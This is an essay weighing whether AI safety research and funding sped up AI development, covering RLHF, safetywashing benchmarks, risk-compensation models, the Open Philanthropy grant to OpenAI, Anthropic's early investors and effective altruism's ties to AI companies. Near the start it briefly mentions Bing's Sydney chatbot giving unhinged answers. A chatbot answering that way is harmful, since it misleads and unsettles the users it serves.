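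Ngo also points to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which he says had no RLHF and gave some fairly unhinged answers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had doubted that a method as easy as RLHF would work. After his team tried it on a chatbot called Sparrow, he said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis had no obvious reason to exaggerate the importance of a method he had doubted. The evidence suggests that RLHF made chatbots easier to sell, though it doesn't show how long companies would have taken to find another way.

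Christiano also argued that some acceleration could be good. In his view, without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. Researchers call the unused potential that builds up in the meantime an overhang. On this view, the most important period is when AI is close to being dangerous, because governments are then paying attention and researchers can study the systems that worry them. Using up the easy gains early might lengthen that period, even if it also starts sooner.

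Ngo replies that people have used the same reasoning to defend speeding up one input to AI after another, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back later. Marks agrees that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect. He instead offers scientific reasons for studying RLHF. Debate, for example, may also use human ratings, so researchers need RLHF as a comparison to tell whether the debating itself helped.

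*Safetywashing* (2024) scored dozens of language models on general capability, using standard tests, and checked how closely their results on safety benchmarks followed those scores. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including benchmarks that measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, the quality that RLHF is designed to improve.

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with models' general capabilities, they will tend to rise as companies build more capable models, whether or not anyone funds safety research. Much of the money spent on raising such a score may therefore fund progress that would have happened anyway. The correlation doesn't show that research aimed at the benchmark makes models more capable, because a better score need not cause greater capability. A benchmark with no correlation could still measure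 something unrelated to extinction.

Funders can use the study to screen projects initially. It recommends that developers claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved by more than capability alone would explain, and that researchers favour problems that will remain as models grow. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had similarly asked researchers to report any gains in general capability alongside gains in safety. A grantmaker could require both figures, but they would not show how a rival company might use the result.

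### Taking more risk with safer systems

Research that only makes a system safer could still raise the risk of catastrophe if it leads a developer to release something the developer would otherwise have held back.

Suppose a company releases a system only if the chance of catastrophe is 1% or less. It has built one with a 2% chance, so it holds the system back. Researchers then cut the risk to 0.9%, and the company releases it. The world now faces a 0.9% risk that it would have avoided without the research. A bolder company would have released the system at 2%, and the same research would have lowered the risk by 1.1 percentage points. If funders don't know which kind of company they are dealing with, the research raises the expected risk when the company is more than 55% likely to be the cautious kind. This example leaves out the benefits of AI and the possibility that a rival releases something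 worse. It also takes the company's limit as given, but a company may accept far more risk than society should, because most of the people it endangers are outsiders.

Economists call this risk compensation. In a well-known 1975 study, Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies in other areas found little or no such effect. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, uses a simple model to work out when it should be large. A company chooses how capable an AI system to deploy, after others have done the safety work, and maximises:

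(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Here C is the system's capability, measured by its value to the company if all goes well. S is the amount of safety work, and k is how much the company prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. The second factor, e^(−C/S), is the chance of survival, which falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. When S is greater than k, the company's best choice is C = S − k, so each extra unit of safety work leads it to deploy an extra unit of capability.

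If k is zero, the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. Safety work raises the chance of survival only when a company considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

These results depend on the company always gaining from more capability. The table sets k to 1 and compares a company with no limit on its capability to one whose capability cannot exceed 1.

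| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 1 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

The percentages are not forecasts, but aviation followed a pattern like the one in the last column. When planes were deadly, hardly anyone flew. Once planes became safe enough for wide use, the number of crashes rose. Further safety work then made each flight much safer, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly. Racing drivers, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster, and studies of NASCAR have found especially strong risk compensation.

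So safety work helps least when developers are holding back a lot because of the danger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion about competing companies. In its model, built with Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and others, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough as each company takes more risk to beat its rivals. But if companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, they can't respond by taking more risk, so the breakthrough makes everyone safer. A breakthrough can also raise total risk in the model, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

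The effect of safety work therefore depends heavily on how much developers are holding back. One reader told Trammell that developers were showing no meaningful restraint and might continue at full speed until they succeeded or caused a disaster. In that case, safety work would simply help. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought there would probably be more once companies could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks.

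*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants competed in pairs and could choose unsafe development, which was faster and paid more but carried a private risk. They often chose it even when that risk could reach 90%. People playing a game have much less to lose than a company with a dangerous model, so the experiment is better evidence about competitive pressure than about how any real developer would behave.

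A developer's limit on acceptable risk can also rise. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines companies that judge a new model by how much risk it adds beyond that of models already on the market. Each company may consider a small increase acceptable, and the increases can accumulate. A safety improvement would then give only temporary protection, because the next release would be judged against whatever risk the industry has come to accept.

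Research can also backfire by slowing down careful companies. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that, without regulation, cautious companies will adopt costly new safeguards and reckless ones won't, so the reckless ones will take the lead. The author admits that the weakest step may be the claim that caution slows a company down. RLHF is a counterexample, because it made products better and all the leading companies adopted it. The argument applies to safeguards that cost money and win no customers, but regulators could require every company to adopt those.

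Funders can choose projects with these effects in mind. Trammell recommends work that makes the next system safer without making a much more dangerous one look acceptable. He also suggests tests that show developers when a system is riskier than they thought, which gives them a reason to hold back. A legal limit on capability would also help, because a developer already at the limit could not respond to better safety research by building a more powerful system.

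## Whether early funding of OpenAI and Anthropic sped up AI

Most AI safety funding goes to organisations that don't build advanced AI. Two exceptions are OpenAI, which received money from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and Anthropic, which several large donors to AI safety invested in a few years later. Critics who argue that safety money has raised the risk of extinction are usually referring to these two cases.

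### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant would provide $10 million a year for three years, about as much as 80,000 Hours thought the whole AI safety field was spending annually. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

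Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from the partnership rather than from the research its money would pay for. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It thought a funder with a role inside OpenAI could encourage alignment research, get to know leading researchers and respond to unforeseen events. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead.

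Open Philanthropy added that general support was likely to be beneficial on its own. It noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, but didn't discuss whether its funding would speed up that work. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

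Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years. In the deeper review, it would consider whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI become one. It does not appear to have published any of these reviews or made further grants to OpenAI. The lack of further grants could mean that it was disappointed. But OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and could then raise far more from investors, so another grant would have mattered much less.

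### What the money changed

One critic later called Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI so obviously bad that everyone involved should lose credibility. The critic argued that the grant probably increased OpenAI's research output, helped OpenAI look safe and encouraged people to work there, while giving Open Philanthropy little lasting influence.

The grant was large for OpenAI. OpenAI's functional expenses in 2017 were about $32 million, based on the $7.9 million it spent on cloud computing, which was a quarter of the total. A $10 million instalment covered nearly a third of that, and the whole grant equalled about a year's spending at that level. Ngo instead compares the grant with all the donations OpenAI ever received. Donors pledged $1 billion when OpenAI launched but reportedly gave only $133 million, so Open Philanthropy provided more than a fifth of the total.

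These figures show how much OpenAI relied on the grant, but not what OpenAI would have done without it. Someone on the funder's side, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would never have got going without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so raised its next round and created the for-profit arm sooner. The other donors might instead have given more. The same person also hoped that the grant had slowed AI down.

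A sceptic replied that frontier research is unpredictable and that money buys more attempts. The sceptic compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. These odds and the price per draw are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. With the $103 million that OpenAI received from other donors, the chance of at least one success is 64%. With the additional $30 million grant, it is 74%. If other donors had replaced the grant, the chance would have been 74% anyway. If they had paid the full $1 billion they pledged, the grant would have made almost no difference.

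The defender answered that AI laboratories can raise money with a good story and modest results, so OpenAI wouldn't have needed a breakthrough to replace $30 million. The defender also pointed to the $1 billion in pledges, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the donors never paid most of that money.

OpenAI's cash forecasts from 2017 to 2019, any offers it had from other funders, and a record of the experiments it postponed for lack of money would help to settle whether early funding sped up AI. One piece of public evidence favours the funder. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, it was clear by 2017 or 2018 that scaling up AI would take billions of dollars, and Elon Musk tried to take control of OpenAI. A grant of $30 million could not have met that need, so OpenAI would have had to find investors either way. The grant may still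 have brought some early results forward, but it is less likely to have decided whether OpenAI succeeded.

### What the board seat achieved

In a later podcast interview, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said that whether the grant was good was a separate question from whether OpenAI was good for the world, since much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He did not consider it one of Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

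Little is publicly known about what Karnofsky did on the board. The funder's defender said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. A forum user recalled Ajeya Cotra saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements kept her from describing them. Outsiders can't check that claim or weigh the changes against any downsides of the funding.

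Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

The critic treats this as proof that the seat was worth little. A defender of the grant pointed out that prediction markets had given Altman's removal a real chance of lasting, and that if it had lasted, few people would call the influence underwhelming. That is a fair defence of the original decision, because a reasonable bet can lose. But the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and still could not keep him out once staff and investors took his side. A future funder should expect a board seat to be worth less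 than its formal powers suggest.

The argument started again in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the company. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) puts the risk from AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and argues that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rises to the occasion. He sits on a safety committee that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can halt the release of a model. Ngo objected that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, himself included, to behave with less integrity. When questioned, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and had never disclosed this publicly. He said he no longer held OpenAI shares. His seat did not depend on a grant, but like Karnofsky's,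 it gives a director access in exchange for some freedom to speak.

### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. In 2021 the company raised $124 million in a round that it says Jaan Tallinn led. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, who is Open Philanthropy's main donor, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

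Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round in April 2022. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported that the company had 40 employees. Anthropic said the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part, and Tallinn invested again. When FTX collapsed that November, its balance sheet listed a $500 million investment in Anthropic, which suggests that most of the round came from Bankman-Fried's companies.

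The two rounds came to $704 million, more than 23 times the OpenAI grant. Unlike the grantmaker, the investors received shares, so they could have been hoping for safer AI, a profit or both. Anthropic said it would use the first round for research on making large AI systems more reliable, easier to interpret and better at using human feedback. Dario Amodei said the investors supported this mission and that Anthropic expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

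Anthropic's founders included people who had led work on GPT-3, so they could probably have found other investors. It is much less certain that they could have raised $704 million elsewhere before ChatGPT showed how popular chatbots could be. Anthropic's early funding is therefore more likely than the OpenAI grant to have changed what happened.

### Whether a careful competitor helps

Anthropic's supporters argue that somebody was going to build these systems, and that it is better for one of the leading companies to worry about losing control of them. Such a company can do safety research on the most capable models and set an example for rivals. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 linking its models' capabilities to the precautions it would take, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large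 AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. One of Ngo's readers thinks Anthropic would probably support efforts to pause AI development.

Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT, and for its early work on interpretability. But in *What just happened?* he complains that the company built more powerful AI and called it alignment research. Anthropic's first paper was about training a language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that such general assistants hardly existed yet, so the researchers were inventing the thing they proposed to align. He also argues that Amodei helped start the AI race by scaling up OpenAI's models, and that Amodei now cites the race as a reason for Anthropic to compete.

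Anthropic has become less restrained in some ways. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* describes how Anthropic's informal commitment not to release models more capable than its rivals' ended in June 2024, and how the company weakened a commitment about dangerous models in 2026. SB 53 is a modest achievement, since each company writes its own framework and can make it weak.

The same essay gives the best reason to doubt that Anthropic made much difference to the race. In July 2024, a model from Meta scored one point below Anthropic's best model on an index of AI capabilities. A year later, Musk's company xAI matched one of OpenAI's leading models. A promise by the three safety-minded companies to slow down would have had little effect unless Meta, xAI and Chinese developers had slowed down too.

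But these rivals were catching up after ChatGPT had drawn money and talent into the field. Their progress in 2024 and 2025 is good evidence that Anthropic could not have stopped the race by then. It is much weaker evidence about how soon the race would have started if safety-minded researchers had not helped scale up language models in 2019 and 2020.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if an ordinary company builds the decisive system and 5% if a careful one does. If funding a careful company gives it a 20% chance of being the builder, the overall risk falls to 9%. But if the extra competition also leaves everyone less time to prepare, and this raises the risk from every company by a ninth, the overall risk returns to 10%. Nobody knows the real values, and a modest error in estimating either effect could change whether the funding appears to lower or raise the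 risk.

### The record of the whole movement

Ngo argues more broadly that people who care about AI risk set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and did the reverse. He cites the human-feedback methods behind ChatGPT and work on three other models. At OpenAI, Amodei argued that safety research needed stronger language models, and he led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, partly because this might make its answers more honest. OpenAI reused much of its code in ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, warned colleagues that they were falling behind, and in 2020 helped start its first large language model.

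This is strong evidence that alignment researchers did important capabilities work, but weaker evidence about how much later the same advances would have come without them. Ngo says that GPT-1 was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and he denies that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, because computing was getting cheaper. But one defender of the OpenAI grant guessed that altruistically motivated staff at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. This defender thought the $30 million had a tiny effect by comparison, and that the grant was not the reason most of those staff worked there. If that is right, advice about where to work has mattered more than the money.

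Some of Ngo's readers offered a simpler explanation for the result. Capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak, and drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people want to build it. The community may have had no realistic way of doing better. This is a reasonable defence of the people involved, but it doesn't strengthen the case for spending. A funder who knows that capabilities are easier to advance should expect a project that mixes the two to advance capabilities more than alignment, and should value the project less as a result.

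Another reader objected to Ngo's tally, arguing that anyone who counts OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as harms of the movement should count its benefits just as broadly. The movement warned about AI years before most people took the danger seriously, and governments and the public can now draw on its ideas and experts. The reader thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration, but also found it plausible that recruiting people into the field had done harm overall. The reader advised judging a programme by where it sends people, since jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI are probably bad and jobs that reward them for helping others understand the situation are probably good.

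The community also kept some ideas to itself, which a list of what it built leaves out. One research group recalled noticing in early 2023 that language models would do better with space to write out their thoughts and with software to help them act, but it published nothing on either idea. Ngo gives a similar example of a researcher who knew about prompting models to reason step by step more than a year before the method became common. Such restraint earns people almost no credit or funding. It may not delay progress much either, since others soon found the same methods. But that also suggests that many of the advances Ngo counts against the community might have arrived only a little later without it.

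Researchers disagree sharply about how much alignment research has achieved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Another researcher left his job because he thought existing methods would be enough. Christiano, who has worked on the problem for more than a decade, is more pessimistic, with his figure of 15% within three years. Even if Dalrymple is right, the alignment problem may have been easier than he expected, in which case the people who funded work on it could not take credit for the lower risk.

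### Wealth that depends on AI companies

Many donors and researchers in this field belong to the effective altruism movement. According to Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave $1.25 billion in 2025. As Anthropic prepares to list its shares, critics have shifted their attention from how the movement's funding helped AI companies to how money from those companies may affect the movement.

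Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects the IPO to send billions of dollars to effective altruism and thinks this should worry everyone else. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that effective altruists now give much of the money to other effective altruists.

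If a foundation holds $1 billion in AI shares, a treaty that halved their price would cost it $500 million. Its staff might sincerely support the treaty and still find reasons to fund something else. Groups that test AI companies' models may also depend on grants from such foundations.

So far, the effective altruism movement has not been a reliable ally of the AI industry. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for spreading fear about AI. Most of Coefficient Giving's money came from Facebook, although Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Neither fact shows how grantmakers will behave once much more of their money comes from AI shares.

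Refusing donations from the companies' employees would not slow the companies down, because the employees would be just as rich and would spend the money on something else. It would be better for donors to sell their shares soon after they are allowed to and give the cash, in multi-year grants, to funds they don't control. Organisations that evaluate AI companies could take their core funding from elsewhere. These measures would remove most of the direct financial interest in the companies, though grantees would still want to please potential future funders.

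They would not address personal ties. OpenAI had no shares to sell in March 2017, and the connections Open Philanthropy disclosed were a shared house and an engagement. For a grant like the one to OpenAI, a funder can ask people without such ties to carry out the promised review, and then publish it.
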